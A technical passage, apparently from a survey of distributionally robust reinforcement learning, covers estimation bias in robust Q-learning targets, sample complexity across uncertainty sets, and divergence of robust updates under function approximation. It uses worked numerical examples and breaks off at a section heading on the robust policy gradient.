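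The target still contains the lowest value over all states. This is easy to look up in a table, but an agent with a large state space may have to take the minimum over the states it has visited, or over a batch of them. The minimum over a subset is never below the true minimum, so this error is optimistic too. If one state in 100 is worth 0 and the others are worth 1, a batch of 20 random states misses the bad one 82% of the time. With a contamination radius of 0.2, the estimate of the expected next value is too high by 0.16 on average over all batches.

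Noise in the value estimates has the opposite effect and lowers the worst-case expectation on average. For a fixed nominal distribution, this expectation is a minimum of linear functions of $V$. It is therefore concave in $V$, so zero-mean errors in $V$ bias it downward. For example, if ten states are all worth 1 and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 0.1, the lowest estimate averages 0.85, and the worst-case distribution shifts probability toward a state that is no worse than the others.

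The maximum over actions reverses the direction of the error again, biasing the estimate upward as in ordinary Q-learning. With the same noise, if two actions are equally good, the higher of their two estimates is 0.056 too high on average. The net sign of all these errors depends on the problem, and they need not cancel. In tabular learning with shrinking step sizes, the errors caused by noisy values fade as the values converge, but the plug-in bias remains as long as each update uses a fixed number of samples.

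### More samples per update

The simplest remedy is to draw a batch of next states for each update. This requires a generative model, a simulator that the learner can start from any state and action. For smooth sets such as chi-square, the bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size, so an accuracy of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ samples per update. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, object that such methods in effect estimate the transition probabilities at each state, which model-free learning is supposed to avoid.

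Variance-reduced Q-learning makes better use of large batches. Each round starts by estimating the robust update for a reference Q-table from a large batch. Smaller batches then estimate only the difference between the updates for the current table and the reference. Both updates are computed from the same samples, so much of the noise and bias cancels. *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) proves that this method reaches a chosen accuracy with high probability. The non-robust version needs the fewest samples possible, up to logarithmic factors, but the paper leaves open whether the robust version does.

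Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias altogether by randomising the batch size. Liu and colleagues brought the idea to robust Q-learning in 2022, and Wang and colleagues improved it in their paper on the sample complexity of robust Q-learning. The algorithm draws a number $N$ that equals $n$ with probability $g(1-g)^n$, and then samples $2^{N+1}$ next states. It computes the plug-in estimate from all of them and from the odd-numbered and even-numbered halves separately, and combines them as

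$$\hat V=V(s'_1)+\frac{\Delta_N}{g(1-g)^N},\qquad \Delta_N=f(\hat p_{\text{all}})-\tfrac12 f(\hat p_{\text{odd}})-\tfrac12 f(\hat p_{\text{even}}),$$

where $s'_1$ is the first sampled state. On average, $\Delta_n$ is the change in the plug-in estimate when the batch doubles from $2^n$ to $2^{n+1}$. Dividing by the probability of drawing $n$ makes each change count fully in the average. The sum of all the changes leads from the one-sample estimate, which for a Kullback–Leibler ball is $V(s'_1)$, to the true robust value.

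In the example, a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.082 gives a robust value of 0.3. The one-sample term averages 0.5, the first correction contributes $-0.1$ on average, and the later corrections together contribute another $-0.1$, so the estimator averages 0.3. Individual targets can be far from this average. With $g=5/8$ and $N=0$, two samples that disagree give a correction of $-0.2/0.625=-0.32$, so the estimated next value is either 0.68 or $-0.32$, even though no state is worth less than 0.

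The parameter $g$ controls the trade-off between batch size and noise. Each update samples $2g/(2g-1)$ next states in expectation when $g > 1/2$, which is 5 at $g = 5/8$, and infinitely many when $g \le 1/2$. Liu and colleagues chose $g$ below $1/2$, so their expected batch size is infinite. Wang and colleagues chose $g$ between $1/2$ and $3/4$, which keeps both the expected batch size and the variance finite. In an inventory problem with 300 runs per method, their version had a lower error at every sample count.

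### Updating the dual variable alongside the values

Another way to avoid the plug-in bias is to choose the dual variable from earlier samples and compute the target from a new one. For a fixed dual variable, the total variation dual and the duals of the penalised problems below are linear in the nominal distribution, so one new sample gives an unbiased estimate of the dual objective. Any dual variable gives a lower bound on the worst case. An inaccurate one therefore makes the target too low on average and the agent overcautious, whereas the plug-in bias makes the target too high. In the total variation example, a cap of 0.5 gives an average target of 0.15 instead of 0.3. This error disappears as the dual variable approaches its optimal value.

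*Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) stores a dual variable for every state-action pair and updates it by stochastic gradient steps. Because the gradients can be unbounded when the uncertainty set has a fixed radius, the method replaces the radius with a penalty on nature of $\lambda$ per unit of divergence. A smaller $\lambda$ means more robustness. For any radius and starting distribution, some $\lambda$ gives the same optimal robust value.

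With a generative model, their algorithm takes many gradient steps on the dual variable between updates of the values, and the number of samples it needs grows as $\epsilon^{-4}$. On a chain of ten states, increasing the gradient steps per update from 10 to 100 reduced the final error. A second version learns from a single trajectory and updates both the dual variable and the values at each step. Its error shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$ after $t$ steps if the dual objective is sufficiently curved at its maximum. This version performed poorly at the lowest penalty coefficient tested, 0.5, which Yang and colleagues attribute to numerical problems with the step size.

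*Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) updates the quantities needed for the gradient fastest, the dual variable more slowly and the Q table slowest, so that when each slower one is updated, the next faster one has nearly settled. Wang and Zhang note that the analysis proves convergence but gives no rate. For chi-square sets, the target contains the square root of a conditional second moment, which cannot be estimated without bias from a single transition. For chi-square robust Q-learning from a single trajectory, Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025) rewrite this target as an optimisation over auxiliary variables and hold the target fixed for blocks of updates.

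Wang and Zhang dispense with the dual variable. For a small Kullback–Leibler radius $\sigma$, the worst case is approximately

$$\mathbb E_{p^0}[V]-\sqrt{2\sigma\operatorname{Var}_{p^0}(V)}.$$

In the example with radius 0.082, this gives 0.297 instead of 0.3. The variance depends only on the averages of $V$ and $V^2$, and a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of each. The algorithm keeps running estimates of both averages for every state and action. It updates these estimates with larger steps than it uses for the values, so that they keep up as the values change.

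If each state has a unique best action, their central limit theorem shows that $\sqrt n$ times the error after $n$ iterations approaches a normal distribution with a known formula for its covariance. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the usual rate for averages of independent samples. Wang and Zou's one-sample method already achieves this rate for contamination sets, but the earlier methods that Wang and Zhang review for Kullback–Leibler and similar sets need more samples per update, converge more slowly or have no proven rate.

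The method converges to the solution of the approximate equation, so an error proportional to the radius remains however long the agent trains. The proof also needs $\gamma(1+\sqrt{2\sigma})<1$, which at $\gamma=0.9$ restricts the radius to about 0.006. This condition may be stricter than necessary. When Wang and Zhang tested an inventory problem with $\gamma=0.7$ and radius 0.1, just outside the permitted range, the error still fell at almost exactly the predicted rate, and the theoretical 95% region contained 92.8% of 1,000 runs. The method requires a generative model, and they leave the single-trajectory case open.

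### Caution that fades with experience

The same tools can protect against sampling error. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary (2019) aim for an agent that is cautious while its estimates are poor and optimal in the ordinary sense later. Their uncertainty set is a Kullback–Leibler ball around the policy's action probabilities rather than the transition probabilities, and its radius shrinks as a power of the number of visits to a state. The resulting values are lower bounds on those from exact evaluation, and the policy converges to the ordinary optimum.

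The method gives no protection when the policy is deterministic, because a Kullback–Leibler ball around a deterministic policy contains only that policy. The convergence theorem also sets the radius to zero in any state with fewer than $t/S$ visits after $t$ steps, where $S$ is the number of states. These rarely visited states have the least reliable estimates.

### What robustness costs in samples

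Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to guarantee a given accuracy $\epsilon$. In an ordinary problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and a generative model, the lowest possible sample complexity is of order $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$. Shi and colleagues asked whether robustness increases it. They studied the model-based method, which draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair and runs robust value iteration on the observed frequencies.

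For total variation, robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to logarithmic factors, and it needs fewer when the radius is well above $1-\gamma$. The upper and lower bounds on the number of samples match. For chi-square, robust learning can need many more samples than ordinary learning. At a radius of about 1, the number grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, which at $\gamma=0.99$ is roughly 100 times what ordinary learning needs.

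The contrast between total variation and chi-square remains when both are equally cautious. In the example, a total variation radius of 0.2 and a chi-square radius of 0.16 gave the same robust value. At $\gamma=0.99$ and ignoring constants, the formulas give one twentieth of the ordinary number of samples for total variation and at least nine times the ordinary number for chi-square.

Total variation sets require fewer samples because the worst-case model can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\sigma$, the radius of the set, from any state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of any state exceeds that of the worst state by at most about $1/\sigma$, and a smaller spread of values is easier to estimate. The lower sample requirement reflects a less ambitious goal. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the set includes almost every distribution, so the data have little effect on the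 result.

Robust values under a chi-square uncertainty set take many samples to estimate because the worst-case distribution can make rare events much more likely. At radius 1, it can raise the chance of a disaster from 0.0001 to about 0.01. A set of 1,000 samples misses that disaster about 90% of the time, and the plug-in estimate then assigns it zero probability. A total variation set still allows transitions to the disaster state, provided that the learner knows the state exists.

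| Setting and method | Order of samples needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary problem, best possible | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$ |
| Total variation, model-based (Shi and colleagues) | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\min\Big\{\dfrac1{1-\gamma},\dfrac1\sigma\Big\}$ |
| Chi-square, model-based (Shi and colleagues) | at most $\dfrac{SA(1+\sigma)}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$ |
| Kullback–Leibler, multilevel Monte Carlo (Wang and colleagues) | at most $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\,p_{\min}^6\,\sigma^4}$ |
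| Chi-square penalty, gradient steps on the dual (Yang and colleagues) | at most $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^7\epsilon^4}\max\Big\{\dfrac1{\lambda^2(1-\gamma)^4},16\lambda^2\Big\}$ |

The last two bounds are probably far from tight. In the bound for multilevel Monte Carlo, $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability of any next state or reward, and halving it multiplies the bound by 64. Some dependence on $p_{\min}$ is unavoidable, because the learner has to observe the rare outcomes. But the factor $\sigma^{-4}$ makes the bound go to infinity as the radius $\sigma$ goes to zero, even though the problem then reduces to ordinary Q-learning. Wang and colleagues expect a better proof to remove this factor. Their experiments also suggest a dependence of $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, as in ordinary Q-learning, instead of $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$.

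Average-reward problems need a different argument, because the robust operator no longer contracts in the usual distance. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) constructs a different distance in which it does contract, assuming that the process mixes well under the policies and models considered. Its Q-learning method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples for contamination, total variation and Wasserstein sets. For its actor-critic method, the number of samples grows with $SA$ for contamination sets but with $(SA)^2$ for total variation and Wasserstein sets, whose worst cases take more than one sample to estimate.

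### States that the data never show

With a generative model, the learner can sample transitions from any state, but an agent that learns by acting in the training environment sees only the states it reaches, and the worst-case environment may lead to others. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that no algorithm can learn efficiently in general under these conditions.

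Their example has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. Episodes last three steps and start in the good state, which the agent never leaves in training. In the bad state, one of two actions is more likely to lead back to the good state. Under a total variation set of radius $\rho$, nature moves the agent to the bad state with probability $\rho$, so the robust value depends on the action chosen there, but the agent cannot learn from training which action is better.

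Suppose $\rho=0.2$ and the two actions lead back with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. Choosing the wrong one lowers the robust value by $0.2\cdot(0.9-0.3)=0.12$. The learner can only guess, so it loses 0.06 per episode on average, and this loss never shrinks. Lu and colleagues prove that the total shortfall in robust value over $K$ episodes of length $H$ can grow in proportion to $\rho HK$. With a generative model, the learner could identify the better action from a modest number of queries to the bad state.

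Full support does not guarantee efficient learning. If the good state leads to the bad one with probability $2^{-H}$, every state is reachable in training, but the agent needs exponentially many episodes to learn about the bad one. Dong and colleagues claimed in 2022 that full support was enough for efficient learning, but Lu and colleagues report an essential flaw in the proof. Wang and Zou's result for a single trajectory is consistent with the hardness theorem because its sample bound grows as the least visited state-action pair becomes rarer. Offline data can also be enough, but only if they cover the states nature can reach.

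Learning becomes feasible if the lowest robust value over all states is zero. Lu and colleagues prove that the total variation worst case then equals $1-\rho$ times the worst case over a smaller set, in which each probability is at most $1/(1-\rho)$ times its nominal value. If the next state's value is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $\rho=0.2$, the probability of the bad state can rise to 0.625, and the worst case is $0.8\cdot0.375=0.3$, as before. The smaller set can leave out unseen states because moving probability to one is now at worst equivalent to ending the episode's rewards, and the agent knows that this has value zero without visiting the state.

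The condition holds if the process has a failure state that yields no reward and that the agent cannot leave, such as the broken machine in the earlier example. Lu and colleagues combine robust planning with a bonus for rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. Their algorithm finds a policy whose robust value is within $\epsilon$ of the best after about $\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. They apply it to inventory control, where a backlog beyond a set limit counts as failure.

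Adding an artificial failure state would satisfy the condition in any problem with non-negative rewards. Without uncertainty this is harmless, since the agent never goes there. In a robust problem, it gives the adversary a new place to send the agent, and the optimal policy may change. Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets exclude states with zero nominal probability, which removes the need to learn about those states but leaves the agent unprotected against them. States that are rare in training remain hard to learn about, and a chi-square adversary can make them a hundred times more likely.

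## Why robust updates can diverge with function approximation

Most of the convergence results so far assume that the algorithm stores a separate value for every state. With function approximation, an update can also change the values of states that nature can choose but that rarely or never appear in the training data. Repeated robust updates can then diverge, even in problems where ordinary updates converge.

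### Two steps that contract in different norms

A fitted update applies the robust Bellman operator to the current value function and then fits the approximation to the result, usually by least squares. The robust operator shrinks the largest error over all states by the factor $\gamma$. Least squares minimises the average squared error over the states in the data, but it can increase the largest error. Suppose $V(s_1)=w$ and $V(s_2)=2w$, as in the earlier example of divergence, and all the data come from $s_1$. If the Bellman update gives 1 in both states, the fit sets $w=1$, and the value in $s_2$ becomes 2 instead of 1.

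Ordinary policy evaluation avoids this problem when the data come from the policy itself, because its operator also contracts in an average norm. Let $d(s)$ be the share of the data in state $s$, and let $\lVert V\rVert_d=\sqrt{\sum_s d(s)V(s)^2}$. If $d$ is a stationary distribution of the nominal process, then

$$\sum_s d(s)\Big(\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)V(s')\Big)^2\le\sum_s d(s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)V(s')^2=\sum_{s'}d(s')V(s')^2.$$

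The inequality holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and the equality holds because one step of the process leaves $d$ unchanged. Averaging over next states therefore never increases the norm. Discounting multiplies the norm by $\gamma$, and the least-squares fit cannot increase it.

A robust update replaces $P$ with the worst-case distribution, but $d$ still comes from the nominal process, so the equality fails. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017) point out in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* that robust methods are therefore always off-policy. Wang and Zou call the setting "off-transition-kernel" because the mismatch is in the transition probabilities and remains even if the data come from the policy being evaluated.

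### A two-state example

We keep the values $V(s_1)=w$ and $V(s_2)=2w$, and let each state lead back to itself in the nominal model. All rewards are 0, the discount factor is 0.95, the contamination radius is 0.1, and the data come only from $s_1$. The fitted robust update is then

$$w'=0.95\,\big[0.9\,w+0.1\min(w,2w)\big].$$

If $w$ is positive, the minimum is $w$ and the weight shrinks by 5% per update. If $w=-1$, the second state has an estimated value of $-2$, so the target is $0.95\cdot(-0.9-0.2)=-1.045$. Fitting this target at $s_1$ also lowers the estimate at $s_2$ by twice as much, so the next worst case is even lower. The weight's magnitude grows by 4.5% per update, and the weight reaches about $-82$ after a hundred updates. The true robust value is 0, and the ordinary update, $w'=0.95w$, converges to it from any starting point. A robust run can therefore look stable until noise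 pushes the weight below zero.

Data from the second state help the update converge, because the weight there is fitted to a target that discounting has pulled towards zero. The robust update still diverges unless $s_2$ supplies more than about 18% of the data, whereas the ordinary update converges for any mix. A smaller radius $\sigma$ also helps. If all the data come from $s_1$, each update multiplies a negative $w$ by $0.95(1+\sigma)$, so the weight diverges once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.053, or about 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$.

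The results below assume that every step in both states earns the same reward. With other rewards, the fitted update may have several fixed points or none.

| Reward per step | True robust value | Weights that the fitted update leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 and −22.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −20 | none |

### A condition that rules out divergence

Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation*, made what they believed was the first attempt to solve large robust problems by approximation. They study the projected robust operator, which is the robust update followed by the least-squares fit. An earlier version, Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, gives a condition under which this operator contracts. Let $\hat P$ be the transition probabilities that generate the data. There must be a number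 $\beta<1$ such that

$$\gamma\,P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\le\beta\,\hat P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))$$

for every model $P$ in the uncertainty set and all non-terminal states $s$ and $s'$.

The proof compares the robust updates of two value functions $V$ and $W$. At any state, the updates differ by at most $\gamma$ times the average of $|V-W|$ under some model in the set. By the condition, this is at most $\beta$ times the average under $\hat P$. Since $d$ is a stationary distribution of $\hat P$, the argument for the ordinary operator applies, and the combined step contracts by the factor $\beta$. It has a unique fixed point, whose error is at most of order $1/(1-\beta)$ times the smallest error the features allow. If the algorithm estimates the averages from a long trajectory, the weights converge to this fixed point as the trajectory and the number of updates grow.

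The two-state example violates the condition because nature can move the agent from $s_1$ to $s_2$ with probability 0.1, while the nominal probability is 0, so no $\beta$ satisfies $0.095\le\beta\cdot0$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since at a radius of 0.05 the update converges even though the example still violates the condition.

The condition is very restrictive for long planning horizons. At $\gamma=0.95$, nature can raise a transition's probability by at most about 5.3% of its value in the data, and at $\gamma=0.99$ by at most about 1%. It can redirect a total of less than $1-\gamma$ of the probability per step among non-terminal states, or about one transition per planning horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Contamination and total variation sets violate the condition at any positive radius if some non-terminal state has nominal probability zero. Chi-square sets avoid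 that problem, but in the earlier example with next-state probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the radius would have to be below about 0.0007 at $\gamma=0.95$, while the example used 0.1.

Tamar and colleagues knew of no way to relax this restriction for general features, but they exempt transitions to terminal states, whose value is known to be zero. The condition therefore holds with $\beta=\gamma$ if model errors can only end an episode early. They also show that storing exact values for the problematic states is not enough, because the iteration can diverge even if the condition fails at only one state and that state's value is not approximated.

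The exemption is useful in stopping problems, where the only decision is when to end the process. If the condition holds for the policy that never stops, it holds for all policies. Tamar and colleagues applied their method to American put options, which give the owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price at any time before expiry. They estimated the chance of a price rise from simulated histories and used a confidence interval as the uncertainty set. Over 200 repetitions, the robust policy's payoffs were higher than the ordinary policy's at the low percentiles and lower at the high percentiles. Since the test prices came from the same process as the data, the experiment measures only protection against sampling error.

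The condition is unnecessary for methods that predict each value as an average of fitted values, such as grouping similar states into bins. Averaging cannot increase the largest error, so the combined step contracts in the maximum norm for any uncertainty set. In the two-state example, a single bin gives both states the value $w$, which shrinks by 5% per update whatever its sign. However, averaging makes the value function coarser.

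### Least-squares methods with an unknown simulator

Tamar and colleagues assume that the uncertainty sets are known. Roy and colleagues consider a learner that can sample from a simulator but does not know its transition probabilities. The learner knows the shape of the set around the nominal distribution, such as a ball, but cannot tell which parts of the ball contain negative probabilities. It therefore uses a proxy set that ignores the requirement that probabilities be nonnegative. It estimates the worst-case value by adding a correction, computed over the proxy set, to the value of the sampled next state.

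With linear features, their convergence theorem needs the condition of Tamar and colleagues and a second inequality, $\beta^2+\gamma^2\kappa^2<\tfrac12$, where $\kappa$ measures how far the proxy set extends beyond the true one. If there are no terminal states, summing the first condition over all next states shows that $\beta$ is at least $\gamma$. The second inequality then requires a discount factor below 0.71, which corresponds to a planning horizon of about three and a half steps. If the two sets are identical, $\beta<1$ is enough. But when the true set is a ball around the nominal distribution, the sets are identical only if every state can be reached from every state in one step, which is not the case in most simulators.

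Panaganti and Kalathil (2020), in *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extend the approach to multi-step targets. An exact multi-step robust target nests one worst case inside another at every step, which is hard to estimate from samples. They instead follow the nominal trajectory and, at each step, add a correction computed from the current value function. If the uncertainty set is known exactly, the true robust value is still a fixed point. Their robust least-squares policy iteration alternates between this evaluation and greedy policy improvement.

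They prove that the evaluation converges and bound how far the resulting policies are from optimal. Their condition simplifies to $2\beta+\rho\gamma<1$, where $\rho$ measures the mismatch between the proxy set and the true one. Without terminal states, this requires a discount factor below one half, regardless of the number of steps in the targets. Part of the restriction comes from the proof, which bounds the nominal part of the update and the correction separately. With one-step targets and an exact set, the method uses the same operator as Tamar and colleagues, whose proof requires only $\beta<1$.

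Panaganti and Kalathil report that the algorithm also converged when the discount factor violated their assumption. They trained policies on the default versions of three standard control tasks (a pole on a cart, a car in a valley and a two-link pendulum), then tested them under changes that included random actions in all three tasks and a different force, gravity or pole length in the cart task. Averaged over 100 runs, the robust policies did consistently better than non-robust ones and about as well as "soft-robust" policies, which are optimised for average performance across models. The experiments suggest that the method is more stable than its theorem guarantees, but three small tasks cannot rule out divergence on other tasks.

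### Gradient methods and false solutions

Roy and colleagues instead minimise the squared distance between the current value function and its projected robust update, which keeps this error from growing without bound. In the two-state example with zero rewards and a negative weight, the distance is $|w-1.045w|=0.045|w|$. Gradient descent on its square moves the weight back to zero, although slowly because the error surface is almost flat.

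The gradient contains a product of two expectations, which a single sampled transition cannot estimate without bias. As in ordinary gradient-corrected temporal-difference learning, the algorithm keeps a second set of weights, updated with larger steps, to estimate one of the two factors. Roy and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, the algorithm converges to a local minimum, even with smooth nonlinear approximations. Their result does not require Tamar and colleagues' condition. They use the same proxy set for every state and action to keep the computation manageable.

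Wang and Zou develop a version for contamination sets, called robust TDC, that needs no proxy set and no restriction on the discount factor. The lowest value over all states is not a smooth function of the weights, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. The resulting error in the robust values is at most $\gamma\sigma\log S/((1-\gamma)\varrho)$, where $S$ is the number of states and $\varrho$ sets the sharpness of the approximation. The squared gradient shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, as in the non-robust method with nonlinear approximation. However, each update must sum over every state to compute the smooth minimum, which is a serious limitation in the large problems that function approximation is meant for.

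The theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and the values there can be badly wrong. With a reward of 1 per step in the two-state example, descent from any negative weight leads to a weight of $-22.2$, where the projected error is zero but the true value is 20. With a reward of $-1$, no weight solves the equation, and the method settles near 0 although the true value is $-20$.

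Wang and Zou compared robust TDC with ordinary TDC over 30 runs on Frozen Lake, a small grid world with slippery moves. Robust TDC converged faster, and ordinary TDC could diverge when the training and test environments differed strongly. They measured the size of the gradient, which indicates whether a method has settled but not whether its values are accurate.

### Neural networks with a learned dual function

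With continuous states, an algorithm cannot solve a separate worst-case problem for every state and action. Robust fitted Q-iteration, which Panaganti and colleagues introduced in 2022 for offline data and total variation sets, instead trains a second network to approximate the solutions. This works because the dual variable can be a function $g(s,a)$. Choosing the best function gives the same average loss as choosing the best value separately at every pair, so one training problem replaces all the separate ones. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) extends the idea to other divergences.

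Suppose that the lowest possible value is known to be zero, as with a failure state. The dual form for total variation then becomes

$$\max_\alpha\Big\{(1-\sigma)\alpha-\mathbb E_{p^0}\big[(\alpha-V)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Each round has three steps:

1. For every stored transition, compute the next value $V(s')=\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ from the current network.
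2. Train the dual network to minimise the average of $(g(s,a)-V(s'))_+-(1-\sigma)g(s,a)$.
3. Fit a new value network to the targets $r+\gamma\big[(1-\sigma)g(s,a)-(g(s,a)-V(s'))_+\big]$.

In the earlier example with next values of 10, 6 and 0, the best dual value at a radius of 0.1 is 10. The bracket in the third step is 9, 5 or $-1$ depending on the sampled state, and it averages to the correct value of 5.8. If the dual network outputs 6 instead, the average falls to 4.2, which is too conservative.

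Overfitting has the opposite effect. In continuous problems, each state-action pair usually appears only once in the data, so a dual network that memorises the data repeats the one-sample bias described in the previous section. The bracket then averages 6.12, the contamination value, instead of 5.8. The method avoids this bias only if the dual network generalises across similar states and actions.

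Robust fitted Q-iteration has a finite-data guarantee. According to *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee requires an accurate dual network, completeness and coverage. The next part explains completeness and coverage.

In 2019, Mankowitz and colleagues proposed a simpler method for continuous control that needs no dual form. The uncertainty set consists of a few simulators. For each state and action, the algorithm gets a next state from every simulator and uses the lowest expected next value in the target. With deterministic simulators, this gives the exact worst case for the current value function. With random simulators, each expectation needs several samples. For example, suppose two identical simulators each produce a next state worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The minimum of one sample from each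 averages 0.25, but the lowest expected value is 0.5.

Divergence can also occur with a finite set of simulators. In the two-state example with zero rewards, suppose a second simulator always moves the agent from $s_1$ to $s_2$. With data only from $s_1$, one update changes a weight of $-1$ to $-1.9$. Running the policy in every simulator would add data from $s_2$ and make such growth less likely.

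### Robust completeness and coverage

A class of functions is complete under the robust operator if the robust update of every function in the class is also in the class. Given enough suitable data, the fitting step can then reproduce the update exactly, which preserves the contraction in the maximum norm. Completeness is a stronger requirement than realizability, which means that the class contains the true robust value function. The two-state example with zero rewards is realizable because $w=0$ gives the true values, but the fitted update still diverges.

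Completeness under the ordinary operator does not imply completeness under the robust one. In the example, the class consists of all multiples of $(1,2)$. The ordinary update turns $(-1,-2)$ into $(-0.95,-1.9)$, which is in the class, but the robust update gives $(-1.045,-1.9)$, which is not. Ghosh and colleagues note that common function classes are not closed under robust operators. A larger network does not necessarily solve this, because the larger class must also contain the updates of the functions it adds.

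The factor models described earlier satisfy the requirement if the rewards are linear in the known mixing weights $u_i(s,a)$. The robust update of any value function is then also linear in these weights, so linear functions of the weights form a complete class. Much of the theory for linear approximation relies on this structure.

Coverage means that the data contain enough examples of every state and action that matter, including those that are likely only under nature's choices. A small average error on the data then implies a small error under other policies and models. A table is always complete, but if the data come only from $s_1$, updates never correct the value in $s_2$. In the example with zero rewards, if the value in $s_2$ starts at $-1$, the value in $s_1$ converges to $-0.66$ instead of 0.

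Data coverage can also help detect false solutions. With a reward of 1 per step, the weight $-22.2$ gives $s_2$ a value of $-44.4$, but the robust update there gives $-41.2$. Data from $s_2$ would reveal the mismatch.

### Theorems for general function classes

Ghosh and colleagues replace the coverage assumption with exploration. Their algorithm learns from episodes of $H$ steps in the nominal environment and keeps a set of value functions with low robust Bellman error on the data. In each episode, it picks the function in this set with the highest initial value, follows the corresponding policy and adds the new transitions to the data. If the optimistic value was wrong, the new data tend to reveal the error.

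The number of episodes needed depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension $d$. Roughly, this is the largest number of policies that the algorithm can try in sequence such that each reveals a robust Bellman error that the data from the earlier ones did not show. The theorem bounds the regret, the total shortfall in robust value over $K$ episodes, by a term of order

$$\sqrt{d\,H^2B^2K},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the dual loss. The average shortfall per episode therefore goes to zero. The bound does not depend directly on the number of states or actions.

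For total variation sets, finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best robust value takes on the order of $H^5\min\{H,1/\sigma\}^2\,d\,\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|)/\epsilon^2$ steps, again up to logarithmic factors. Here $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\mathcal G|$ are the numbers of candidate value functions and dual functions. In the tabular case, both $d$ and the logarithm are of order $SA$, where $A$ is the number of actions, so the bound grows as $S^2A^2$. The model-based bounds in the previous section grow only as $SA$, but they rely on a generative model.

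The theorem assumes robust completeness, a bounded dual loss and a dual class that contains nearly optimal functions. It also assumes that worst-case transitions cannot reach states outside the nominal support, which total variation sets guarantee only under an extra assumption. Without that extra assumption, the hardness result of Lu and colleagues applies. Choosing the best function from the set of plausible ones is a difficult optimisation problem for neural networks, so the theorem is a better guide to how much data is enough than to how to train.

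Two details of the bounds look wrong. The regret bound includes the approximation error of the dual class only once, although a biased worst-case estimate could increase regret in every episode. The sample bounds avoid this problem by setting the error to zero. The printed bound for Kullback–Leibler sets is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so it vanishes as the radius $\sigma$ goes to zero. This cannot be right, because the problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, which still needs data.

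*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to several agents with different goals, each with its own uncertainty set. The algorithm looks for an equilibrium. The regret again grows with $\sqrt K$, and its bound contains no explicit count of states or joint actions. However, the bound can still depend on those counts through the function class. A full table over joint actions has an entry for every combination, so the bound helps only if a much smaller class can represent the robust values.

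Huang and colleagues come closer to an algorithm that uses neural networks throughout. They train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into samples, to imitate the nominal transitions in an offline dataset. Then, for each state and action in fresh data from the current policy, they use this model to generate next states and compute a robust target. Their method covers Wasserstein, total variation, Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets.

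The algorithm trains the critic by minimising the robust Bellman error directly instead of fitting a sequence of targets. The squared difference between a critic and its sampled targets includes the noise in those targets, which would distort the choice of critic. The algorithm therefore fits an auxiliary network to the same targets and subtracts its squared error to cancel the noise. The auxiliary network must be able to approximate the robust update of every candidate critic. Huang and colleagues prove that sufficiently large networks can do this under their smoothness assumptions, so they need not assume unrestricted completeness.

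They bound the critic's error and the robust return of the final policy for finite samples. The bounds require known, smooth rewards and offline data that cover the states and actions visited during training. The nominal transition density must also be smooth and lie between two positive constants on the whole state space, so any state can follow any other in one step. This excludes deterministic simulators and most robots. Robust natural actor-critic, which a later section covers, instead uses uncertainty sets whose worst case is easier to estimate.

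High dimensions are another obstacle. In the theory, the transition model's resolution is proportional to $n^{1/(2d_s+d_a+2\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the number of offline transitions, $d_s$ and $d_a$ are the state and action dimensions, and $\alpha$ measures smoothness. With 17 state dimensions, 6 action dimensions and $\alpha=1$, the exponent is $1/42$, so doubling the resolution would take about four trillion times as much data.

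## From a robust critic to a policy update

A critic only evaluates a policy. To improve it, an actor-critic method such as PPO estimates the gradient of the return with respect to the policy's weights $\theta$. For the robust return, this gradient depends on how often the agent would visit each state in the worst-case model, but PPO's rollouts come from the nominal model. The advantages can also have the wrong sign, even if the critic's robust values are exact.

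### The robust policy gradient

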